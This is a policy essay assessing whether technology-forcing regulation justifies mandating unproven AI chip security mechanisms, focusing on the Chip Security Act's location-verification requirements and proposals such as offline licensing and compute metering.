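# Technology-forcing regulation as a justification for mandating immature AI governance mechanisms

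## Technology-forcing regulation and its use for AI chips

Technology-forcing regulation requires a result that existing technology cannot yet deliver, so that companies will develop technology that can. The standard example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, whose limits on car exhaust led carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter. The United States now restricts exports of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI systems, but smugglers get round the restrictions. Some researchers and campaigners want the law to require features that would make smuggling or misuse easier to catch. Those features exist only as prototypes or designs. If it was reasonable to require cleaner cars before the equipment existed, it may be reasonable to require these features too.

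### Forcing new technology and spreading old technology

Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, define technology-forcing as the tendency of a regulation to make industry develop new technology, and they treat it as a matter of degree. Air-quality standards set purely on health grounds are the most technology-forcing, and rules that require the "best available technology" are the least, because they mainly spread equipment that somebody already uses, a process called diffusion. Either kind of rule can fail because it costs too much or because nobody enforces it, but a technology-forcing rule can also fail because industry never develops the technology.

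In *American Coatings v. South Coast Air etc. Dist* (2012), the Supreme Court of California held that an "achievable" reduction in pollution includes one that depends on technology regulators can reasonably expect to exist by the deadline. The air-pollution agency for greater Los Angeles had limited the solvents in paints and coatings, with final limits due in July 2006. Manufacturers sued, arguing that the agency could require only technology that was already "available", and a lower court found no compliant products in two categories, quick-dry enamels and rust-preventive coatings. The Supreme Court compared two standards in the state's statutes. The standard for new pollution sources is based on what similar sources have "achieved in practice", while the standard for existing sources, which covered paint, requires the greatest reduction "achievable". The court called the "achievable" standard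 technology-forcing.

But the agency based its deadline on manufacturers' estimates. They had said that a new coating takes three to five years to develop if the resin exists and five to seven if it does not, and the agency allowed at least seven. So a rule can be technology-forcing even if the technology it requires is close to what exists and the steps to develop it are fairly well understood.

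Regulators must also choose between a performance standard, which sets a result and lets the firm decide how to reach it, and a design standard, which prescribes the device or method. Resources for the Future's *The Cooling Water Intake Structures Rule* describes a federal rule that contained both, covering the pipes through which power plants draw cooling water. The rule's performance standard required plants to cut deaths of fish and other creatures trapped against the intakes by 80 to 95 percent. The rule also named two technologies that regulators thought would achieve this, a closed-cycle cooling system and a special screen. A plant that must install one of them is following a design standard.

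Ashford and colleagues warn that detailed design standards may discourage innovation even while they spread the best current equipment quickly. Technology-forcing laws have therefore tended to set required results. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016), the 1970 Act did this for cars and power plants, and left firms free to develop or license any device that would pass. A legislator can hardly specify a device that nobody has invented, but could specify one that exists on paper, as the devices in several chip proposals do.

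### Three levels of maturity

"Immature" covers a lot of ground, from a product that needs another year of testing to a diagram. Three levels are enough to keep the cases apart:

- **In commercial use.** Firms sell the mechanism or rely on it in ordinary operation. Google, for example, remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, as the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) notes in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). The general technique is attestation: the chip proves its identity or state with a cryptographically signed statement.
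- **Shown in a prototype.** Somebody has made a working version, but nobody depends on it at scale. Ping-based location verification, which limits how far away a chip can be by timing its signed reply to a server, is at this level. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chip.
- **Not yet built.** The mechanism exists as a design or an idea. One example is a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip that counts the computations it performs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that nobody had fabricated the two leading starting designs or tested them against physical attack.

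Ansari's scale has four steps, and the top one, "currently deployable", includes both functional prototypes and production systems. A government deciding what to make compulsory needs to distinguish the two, because a prototype shows that a technology can work, while commercial use also gives evidence about cost, breakdowns and what happens when thousands of operators run it badly.

A mechanism's maturity also depends on what it is used for. A feature can be in commercial use on millions of devices and still be immature for catching smugglers. Ansari judges that attestation with commercial equipment needs only engineering effort, but that attestation good enough for governance still needs research. The reason, according to CNAS, is that designers of the commercial versions do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

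### Export controls, diversion and what the mechanisms are for

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, using performance thresholds to decide which chips need permission. The restrictions address national security concerns. CNAS lists mass surveillance, cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the possible uses of AI systems that such chips enable. The rules are still changing. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia may sell its H200 chips to China case by case but not its newer Blackwell generation, and Congress is close to barring Blackwell sales by statute for at least 18 months. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued another interim rule to close a loophole (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

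Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that the government has not authorised. It can happen long after a lawful sale, through resellers, third countries or front companies that hide the real buyer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes Nvidia chips reaching China through gray markets, and an allegation that the Chinese firm Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The scale of diversion is disputed, and any figure is uncertain because smugglers conceal their trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. But Ansari quotes the researcher Belfield's remark that most assessments find diversion "relatively small and insignificant".

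Export controls depend on officials being able to tell where a chip went and who is using it, but Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do this. Chip security mechanisms are meant to fill that gap. They are hardware, firmware or software features in or around a chip that help show or control where or how it is used. Location verification would show a seller or regulator that a chip is still at the location approved in its export authorisation. More ambitious mechanisms would control whether the chip runs. CNAS describes an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically and without which the chip stops working.

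### The argument for a mandate, and the main objection

The case for requiring such mechanisms before they are proven runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms will not build what nobody requires.
2. Firms know more than regulators about what is feasible, and may understate it.
3. Past deadlines have produced technology that did not exist when legislators set them.
4. So a government that wants these mechanisms should require them by a date, without waiting for proof that they work.

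However, smugglers will try to defeat a chip tracker, whereas a pollutant does not try to defeat a filter. Evidence that deadlines produce good filters may therefore be of little use in predicting whether they produce good trackers.

Nobody in the published debate appears to apply the term "technology-forcing" to AI chips. The closest phrase is in the CNAS report, which recommends an executive order as a "forcing function" to get government and industry to act. Several publications make essentially the same argument without using the term. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that policymakers write hardware security requirements into export rules, explicitly to create demand for the technology. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, makes the milder argument that a mechanism irrelevant today because nobody sells it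 may become useful once standards, procurement or research mandates bring it into production.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the most combative version of the argument. Trade associations had objected to the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, arguing that the technology must first be validated "at a global deployment scale". The Fund calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose deployment, then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. That complaint is fair, since nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it globally. But the associations had also asked for a technical feasibility and standardization review before any legislation, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports, and such a review would not require global deployment.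 CNAS suggests another way to avoid this problem, which is to deploy early versions in less hostile settings first while rewarding outside hackers for breaking them.

The Fund is also a slightly awkward source to cite in support of technology-forcing, because much of its case is that the technology already exists, which is an argument for diffusion. The bill is closer to diffusion too, since the March 2026 text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law.

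### How well the premises stand up

The claim that firms will not build what nobody requires comes from environmental law. Pollution harms people other than the polluter, so industry generally has too little incentive to develop controls unaided, as the Supreme Court of California put it. Chips look similar, since the seller gets paid wherever the chip ends up. The Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it pays. But attestation reached the market because customers wanted it, and governments can offer rewards as well as penalties. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department promise chip firms access to export markets if they build specified security features. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would allow extra exports of chips that earn a "High Security" certificate. The claim therefore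 shows that somebody has to supply an incentive, but it takes a further argument to show that the incentive should be a mandate.

Regulators depend heavily on the firms they regulate for information about feasibility. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, has legal authority to collect data on control technologies and costs from industry, and uses that data to write national rules. There is now some evidence that the chip industry's public and private statements about feasibility differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is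 Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review.

This is only suggestive, because Foster cosponsors the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and it did not respond when the magazine asked. The two statements also may not conflict. The Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia could believe that while doubting that the software would withstand people paid to fool it.

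Past deadlines have also succeeded outside the car industry. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, clean-air rules of the 1970s spurred engineers to develop commercially viable scrubbers by about 1980, which remove around 90 percent of the sulfur from power-plant smoke. Sometimes the prospect of a rule was enough. Ashford and colleagues found that most firms making asbestos products had substantially complied with the federal workplace standard years before the government issued it. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *EPA's Long History of Forward Looking Standards Under Section 111* documents that US courts have long accepted standards that no existing plant could meet, though a court ruling shows only that such a standard is lawful. These successes are a selected group. Ashford and colleagues note that in the early 1970s regulators set most environmental, health and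 safety standards at levels that existing technology could already reach.

Some advocates also argue for starting early because manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without any of these mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that each year of delay adds to the stock of hardware that is harder to govern. However, starting early does not guarantee that the resulting mechanisms will work.

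### What an opponent changes

The objection about smugglers is that they can adapt to a security device, which makes securing chips a different kind of problem from cleaning exhaust, not just a harder one. An engineer can test an exhaust filter on a stand and expect much the same result on the road. A security test shows only that the people who ran it failed to break the device. A later attacker may have more money and can keep the chip for as long as the attack takes. CNAS says these mechanisms are useful only if they work while adversaries are actively trying to circumvent them. By that standard, a deadline could produce a tracker that satisfies the regulator on the day but fails a year later.

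How serious this is depends on the determined adversary, meaning a person, firm or state that gains by defeating the mechanism and will spend money and skill to do it. Ansari distinguishes three kinds. Commercial firms trying to avoid a licence will mostly look for flaws in firmware, and existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups in permissive countries can also disturb a chip's voltage to corrupt its checks, or work out its secrets from its power use. States can open chips in specialist laboratories and edit the circuits.

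Ansari does not conclude that the mechanisms are hopeless, because editing chips one at a time does not scale to thousands of them. Protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and groups, and leave detectable evidence when a state attacks its own chips. Tamper-evident hardware may therefore be enough where fully tamper-resistant hardware is not achievable. This argument answers the objection better for physical attacks than for software attacks, because once somebody finds a firmware flaw, it can be exploited on every chip of the same model with almost no extra effort.

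Ansari also agrees with the advocates that the work is urgent. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms will take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A mandate is enforceable only because chipmaking is concentrated in a few allied countries, and he thinks that concentration could erode by some point between 2032 and 2036. But unlike the advocates, he concludes that governments should fund the research without enacting rules as if unbuilt mechanisms already existed, because regulators lose credibility when they issue mandates they can't enforce.

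## The Chip Security Act and location verification

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and by early December 2026 it was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The Act has had at least five versions, and whether it counts as technology-forcing depends on the wording of each. The wording is easier to judge if one knows what the leading method of location verification can establish.

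### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

Satellite positioning looks like the obvious way to find a chip. But GPS signals often can't get through data center walls, and attackers can falsify them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Ping-based location verification relies on the travel time of a message instead. Whoever operates the system runs "landmark" servers at known places around the world, and each check has four steps:

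1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature. A valid one shows that the reply came from the chip's own key, and the fresh number shows that it is not a recording of an earlier reply.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took and converts the time into a maximum distance.

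The conversion is one line of arithmetic:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the challenge, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Computing the signature, indirect cable routes and network equipment all add delay, which can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A more cautious operator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because no signal can travel faster. The same 10 milliseconds would then put the chip within 1,500 km.

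Suppose the chip is authorised to be in Singapore, and the landmark server is there too. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from Hainan would need at least 20 milliseconds by fibre and about 13 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and everywhere beyond it. It doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are also within 1,000 km. A second server in another city would narrow the area to the overlap of two circles, but the overlap can still be as big as a country. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has worked on the method, told Transformer that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

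A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. A thirty-millisecond reply could come from a chip in southern China or from one next door to the server on a congested line. The operator can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, since delays can only add to the true travel time. If no fast reply comes, or no reply at all, the operator has reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

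This crude answer may be enough for export controls, because officials mostly need to know that a chip is not in China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reached that conclusion in its 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The report recommends timing-based checks that run purely in software, ideally alongside a central registry of chips so that regulators know where each one is supposed to be. IAPS concedes that the method is much less precise than GPS, but says it is also harder to deceive.

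Timing-based checks have three weaknesses. The timing is only as trustworthy as the chip's secret key and the firmware that uses it. A chip in a facility with no internet connection cannot reply. And a chip in the right building may still be used by a customer who should not have access to it.

### What the versions of the bill would require

The Commerce Department administers US export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Every version of the bill would have Commerce impose a requirement on chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, but the requirement changed between versions.

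| Version | Deadline after enactment | What covered chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" |
| July 2025 draft | One year | The same, but on-site audits and written certifications count |
| August 2025 draft | One year | A mechanism that "permits location verification" |
| March 2026, approved in committee | One year | A mechanism for reliably checking whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
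| June 2026 amendment | One year | The same check, as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |

All five versions of the bill limit Commerce to techniques (or, in the August draft, technology) that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. The phrase appears in the original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), so it was not a late concession to industry. This limit is close to the opposite of technology-forcing because it fixes the standard at enactment. It leaves little room to read the phrase as broadly as the California court read "achievable" in the paint case.

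A supporter could answer that a working prototype already makes a technique feasible, and that the months before the deadline are for turning it into a product. That seems a fair reading, and it would mean the bill forces companies to commercialise a known method. This is more than requiring wider use of equipment already on sale, but much less than requiring companies to invent something new.

One provision of the May 2025 text could have forced new technology. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have had to study additional mechanisms, including protection against tampering, checks on what computations a chip is running, and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. For each mechanism, it would have had to assess feasibility, cost, effects on performance, any new vulnerabilities, and what an attacker would spend to defeat it at scale. Commerce would then have had two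 years to require whichever mechanisms it judged appropriate, including any that nobody had yet built, but it would not have been obliged to require any.

Later drafts cut this back. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up revision from July, deletes the checks on computations and the powers to alter a chip's functions from the list for study. "Additional mechanisms" become "enhancements", and Commerce is to encourage them with incentives such as faster licence processing, although it must still require any that it finds appropriate. The July draft also introduces a list of acceptable methods:

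- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- certifications by a US-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips
- ping-based location verification
- any other method that Commerce decides can verify location "with significant confidence"

The list matters more for the technology-forcing question than the change of deadline does. If Commerce accepts audits, an exporter can comply without any new technology, since auditors have long counted equipment in warehouses.

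The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), the August discussion draft, was an attempt to attach the measure to a larger bill. The draft is unfinished. It gives Commerce two years to study enhancements but only one year to report the results to Congress, and it still contains a drafter's bracketed question about what record exporters must keep. Its provision on enhancements is stricter than the July version's, because Commerce would have to require every enhancement its study identified, without separately judging whether each was appropriate.

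The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 comes closest to a pure performance standard. It demands a result, reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable", as Rehman quotes it. The same limit on feasible techniques follows in that sentence, and audits remain on the list, which weakens the pressure those words could otherwise put on companies. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that any one of about four methods, chosen by Commerce, would satisfy the bill. He also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. That criticism looks right, since an inspection on a predictable timetable is a weaker check than a surprise visit.

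Huizenga's June 2026 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) puts an assessment before the requirement. Commerce would begin work on the day of enactment and recommend mechanisms that are effective, technically feasible and cost-effective, and that preserve American technological leadership. It would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. The amendment drops the words "to the maximum extent practicable" and applies the requirement only "to the extent consistent with" Commerce's recommendations, so Commerce could narrow the requirement by recommending little. Enhancements also become optional, since Commerce "may" require them.

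The June text would also let Commerce waive any part of the measure if it found that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips that lack such mechanisms. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding because Commerce must make all three findings, but it would both enforce the requirement and decide whether to lift it.

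One change in the June text may help enforcement. The 2025 versions required licence holders to tell BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip had moved, changed hands or suffered tampering, but a seller who never checks will rarely obtain such information. The June amendment lets Commerce, though again does not oblige it to, require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. If Commerce did so, licence holders would have to report chips that stop replying, which is useful because a missing reply is often the best warning sign that location verification provides.

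Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the bill would lead to remote shutdown of chips. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", and opponents compare the bill to the Clipper chip, a government-designed encryption device of the 1990s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features, but this overstates the text. Under the clause the Fund relies on, nothing in the bill may be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. The clause does not on its face forbid Commerce from requiring one under other powers, and the June amendment states that it does not limit the department's other enforcement authority. The Fund is right, however, that the bill does not require a kill switch, and a ping used only to measure distance doesn't need one. The same clause also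 prevents the bill from being read as requiring Commerce to mandate physical changes to hardware for location verification.

No version of the bill has a main requirement that is fully technology-forcing, and the later versions are further from being so than the original. The car-exhaust precedent therefore matters less for this bill than its supporters and critics might suppose. The case for the bill depends on evidence that an existing method works well enough against smugglers.

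### From the committee to the defence bill

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Accounts of the vote differ. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which does not record individual votes. *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, and *Chip Security Act*, on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, both give the result as 42–0, and the tracker lists it as "Yeas and Nays", the congressional term for a recorded vote. The recorded vote is better supported. The committee may have held a voice vote and then a recorded one later that day, as committees sometimes do, but this is a guess.

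Supporters then tried to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 it was due to go into the Senate's package of agreed amendments with two other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by Sen. Jim Banks's office. The AI Overwatch Act contains the 18-month bar on Blackwell sales, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The tech industry opposed all three bills, and the administration had not taken a public position. By August the White House was opposed, Semafor reported, and three conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep the bills in the final defence package.

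By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, appears to have been the last important holdout. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. The final text was expected within days.

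As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law but was likely to. The final wording matters because the Commerce Department would have quite different amounts of discretion under "to the maximum extent practicable" and "to the extent consistent with" its recommendations.

### The dispute over readiness

Much of the argument about whether location verification is "feasible" mixes up three claims. The first is that an AI chip can return a signed, timed reply. The second is that companies can run such checks on most of the chips they export. The third, and most demanding, is that the checks would still work against people trying to defeat them.

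The H100 prototypes are good evidence for the claim about signed, timed replies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that pings use security features that advanced chips already have, so companies would not need to redesign the hardware. Transformer reports that Nvidia says its chips can already collect the relevant data.

Foster's account of Nvidia's private remarks, reported by Newsroom America, also supports this claim. It is weaker evidence about operation at scale, because a chip designer can speak more confidently about what its chips do than about how thousands of customers run them.

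Opponents have a stronger case when they discuss operation at scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking "is simply not feasible at scale", because chips are installed inside servers in opaque, many-layered facilities, and that a location means little without its context. The feasibility objection doesn't apply to the ping method, which needs only an occasional reply from the chip, not continuous tracking or a map of the building. The point about context is stronger, because an export authorisation approves a user as well as a place, and a distance limit gives no information about the user.

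A demonstration on a few chips also gives little information about the failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose companies checked a million exported chips every week, and one in a thousand failed to reply for an innocent reason, such as a server under repair. The result would be 1,000 false alarms a week. Many would come from the same few sites, so investigators would not need to make 1,000 separate visits, but somebody would still have to sort the alarms. The real failure rate can be measured only by running the system on a large number of chips, which is the best argument for at least a trial deployment.

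The public evidence is thinnest on whether location verification can resist smugglers. A successful demonstration with a cooperative owner shows that chips can pass the test when their owner is honest, but not how often a dishonest owner would fail it.

In November 2026, without a legal mandate, Nvidia began requiring some overseas cloud firms to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips in data centers. This weakens the premise that companies never build such tools unless the law requires them. But Nvidia acted while a bill that would compel it to act was moving through Congress, much as asbestos manufacturers changed their workplaces before the federal standard arrived, so the threat of a mandate may partly explain its decision. The requirement also makes it harder to argue that monitoring at scale is impossible, though a tool that suits Nvidia's chosen customers may not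 work for every buyer, and its use by those customers is little evidence of how well it would withstand a determined adversary.

### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The institute has also estimated that a system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates can't describe the same system, because $1 million would pay for only 40 of these servers for one year, or 10 for four years. The lower figure is best read as the price of a modest first version, and citing it for worldwide coverage probably understates the cost several times over.

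Even the higher figure is only about 0.2 percent of the $5–7 billion smuggling estimate that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites. But servers are unlikely to be the main expense. Companies would also have to secure the software, keep it working across different customers' networks and deal with chips that don't reply, and neither estimate seems large enough to cover much of that work.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money. That would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Ten people could not do all that and also follow up a large number of alarms abroad.

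The estimate also leaves out what exporters would spend on location verification. Exporters of these chips already need a licence, and the law does not presume that BIS will approve one, so the Congressional Budget Office does not count new licence conditions as a federal mandate on business. The only mandate it counts is a duty on other companies in the supply chain to supply information on request, which it expects to cost less than the reporting threshold of $214 million a year. Neither opponents nor supporters can therefore cite the estimate as evidence of what the mechanisms would cost.

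### CSET's assessment

The most careful evaluation so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It says smugglers are undoubtedly diverting chips to China and other unauthorised countries, though nobody knows exactly how many chips. It compares methods of location verification on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

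Pings and physical inspections are the two strongest methods. CSET judges pings more robust than other electronic ways of locating a device, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections, or inspections in which the owner mails hardware in. Physical inspections are also feasible, but pings are more cost-effective and scale better in the long run as the number of chips grows. The two methods complement each other because a server can repeat a ping as often as needed but can only establish a maximum distance to the chip, while an inspector can examine the chip itself but can't visit every site. CSET therefore favours a centralised ping system, with inspectors following up the leads it produces.

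CSET expects location verification to cost a "feasible but non-trivial" amount and to help enforcement by generating leads and imposing costs on smugglers. But it also finds "significant shortcomings" that limit the method's effectiveness and net value, and believes they have received too little attention in the debate. It leaves policymakers to decide whether to pursue the idea at all.

This is a more modest goal than some of the bill's backers have set. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, "we need confidence" that they don't reach the Chinese military, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). A method that produces leads can be well worth having without providing that confidence, just as burglar alarms are useful to police even though most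 burglars know about them and many alarms are false. It would be dangerous for officials to treat a successful ping as proof and approve larger exports because of it. This could happen, because every version of the bill whose full text is public invites Commerce to recommend more flexible export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms.

If the government does go ahead, CSET's recommendations amount to a staged mandate. Regulators should first require location verification but let each responsible company choose its method, so that industry can develop, test and evaluate the options. After a testing period, BIS could mandate whichever approach had worked best, or keep the choice open. This is a sensible way out of the Catch-22 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund complained of, because the initial requirement produces evidence before regulators commit to one design. The drawback is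 that some exporters would probably pick the weakest method available during the trial.

The June amendment partly follows this sequence. Commerce could let methods vary by region and company, and would review possible enhancements within two years and then annually for three more years. But the department's main assessment comes before deployment and lasts only 210 days. Commerce could consult experts and compare prototypes in that time, but could hardly learn how a system performs once smugglers respond to it.

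CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The 2025 versions of the bill placed the duty to report on the export licence holder, which may not know where a chip has gone after it has been resold. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's use of Fleet Intelligence illustrates such a conflict, because a company that earns money from each sale would be running the system that could reveal the sale as a mistake.

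## Proposals to require chip features that have not been built

Ping-based location verification relies on features that advanced chips already have. Other proposals call for features that would stop a chip from working without permission, record what it computes, or prevent its owner from interfering with it. Nobody has yet shown that any of these features could withstand a determined adversary. Unlike the Chip Security Act, a law requiring them by a fixed date would be technology-forcing in the full sense. If the car-exhaust precedent supports any chip mandate, it should support this kind.

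### Offline licensing

A chip with offline licensing works normally only while it holds a valid digital licence, which covers a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much computation, it shuts down or slows down until the owner obtains another licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. Ansari describes a design by the research organisation RAND in which the chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed. The issuer could refuse to renew a smuggled chip's licence, making the chip nearly worthless.

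The chip must be able to reject forged licences by itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a design in which the issuer signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot alter. Each licence names a single chip, so nobody can use it on another. It also carries a higher number than the one before, so nobody can use it twice.

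*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) argues that existing AI chips could get a minimal version of offline licensing through a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chips would need three fairly common security features: a check that firmware is genuine, a block on reinstalling older firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Intel already sells a similar licensing product, On Demand, which unlocks certain functions of a processor when the customer buys a licence.

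The missing feature is protection against the chip's owner. People will try much harder to break the lock on an AI chip than Intel's lock, because unlocking a smuggled AI chip gives them a machine that no lawful seller would supply, while breaking Intel's lock only avoids a fee. According to the firmware proposal, some attacks could defeat its mechanism, though they might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

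James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Ansari describes 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, or up to 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. He suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for protection against physical attacks. But blocks three times the size would still use only 1.5 percent of the transistors, so space is probably a smaller problem than the fact that nobody has manufactured the design and tried to break it.

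### Compute metering

A licence for a set amount of computation is enforceable only if the chip reliably counts the operations it performs. A reliable count would also be useful without a licence. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but regulators depend on the developers to report the figure.

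The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power use. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter when the owner is hostile. He also cites an assessment that puts tamper-resistant meters at "low technological readiness" because no working prototype exists.

Even a perfect meter would count the work of only one chip. A leading developer may train a model on more than 100,000 chips, so a regulator would have to know which counts to add and how to avoid double counting. A developer could also split a training run into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

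### Workload checks

Metering measures how much a chip has computed, but not what it computed. Workload checks would let the chip's owner prove facts about the computation, such as that a training run used no banned data, without handing over the model.

The crudest check uses patterns of power use and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

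More detailed checks would use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This environment could run a safety test on a model and sign the result. Nvidia's H100 has one, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* noted in 2025 that it did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways around the protections of SGX, Intel's version for ordinary processors.

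In another approach, called proof-of-training, the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, and an inspector reruns selected stretches to check whether each leads from one copy to the next. Such methods still need research to make them both efficient and provably secure.

Some questions cannot be answered with any workload check. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user intends to repair them or exploit them.

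### Tamper-resistant enclosures

Licences, meters and workload checks are unreliable if the owner can open the hardware and alter it. A tamper-resistant enclosure is a sealed housing with sensors that detect attempts to break in. When they detect one, the enclosure wipes the chip's secret keys or permanently disables the chip. Some commercial security modules already delete their keys this way, and a US federal standard, FIPS 140, covers such modules.

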